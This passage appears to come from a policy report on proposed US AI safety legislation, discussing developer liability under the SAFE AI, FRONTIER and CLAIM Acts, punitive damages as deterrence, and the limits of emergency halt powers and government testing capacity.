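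The liability rules target developers. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also proposes civil penalties for companies that break the SAFE AI Act's rules. In October, Rep. Lori Trahan, who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, proposed a separate CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Both proposals would give companies more reason to prevent accidents like the one at Hugging Face. But a company can pay ordinary compensation only until it goes bankrupt, so without something like Weil's punitive damages, such compensation would add little deterrence against the worst disasters.

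Even a well-designed power to halt depends on people who can recognise the danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that compulsory testing will be effective only if the government's testing centre has enough staff and equipment to keep up with every release. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the Act's other measures would not start for 18 months. Until then, an official could order a halt with little more evidence than the government had in June.
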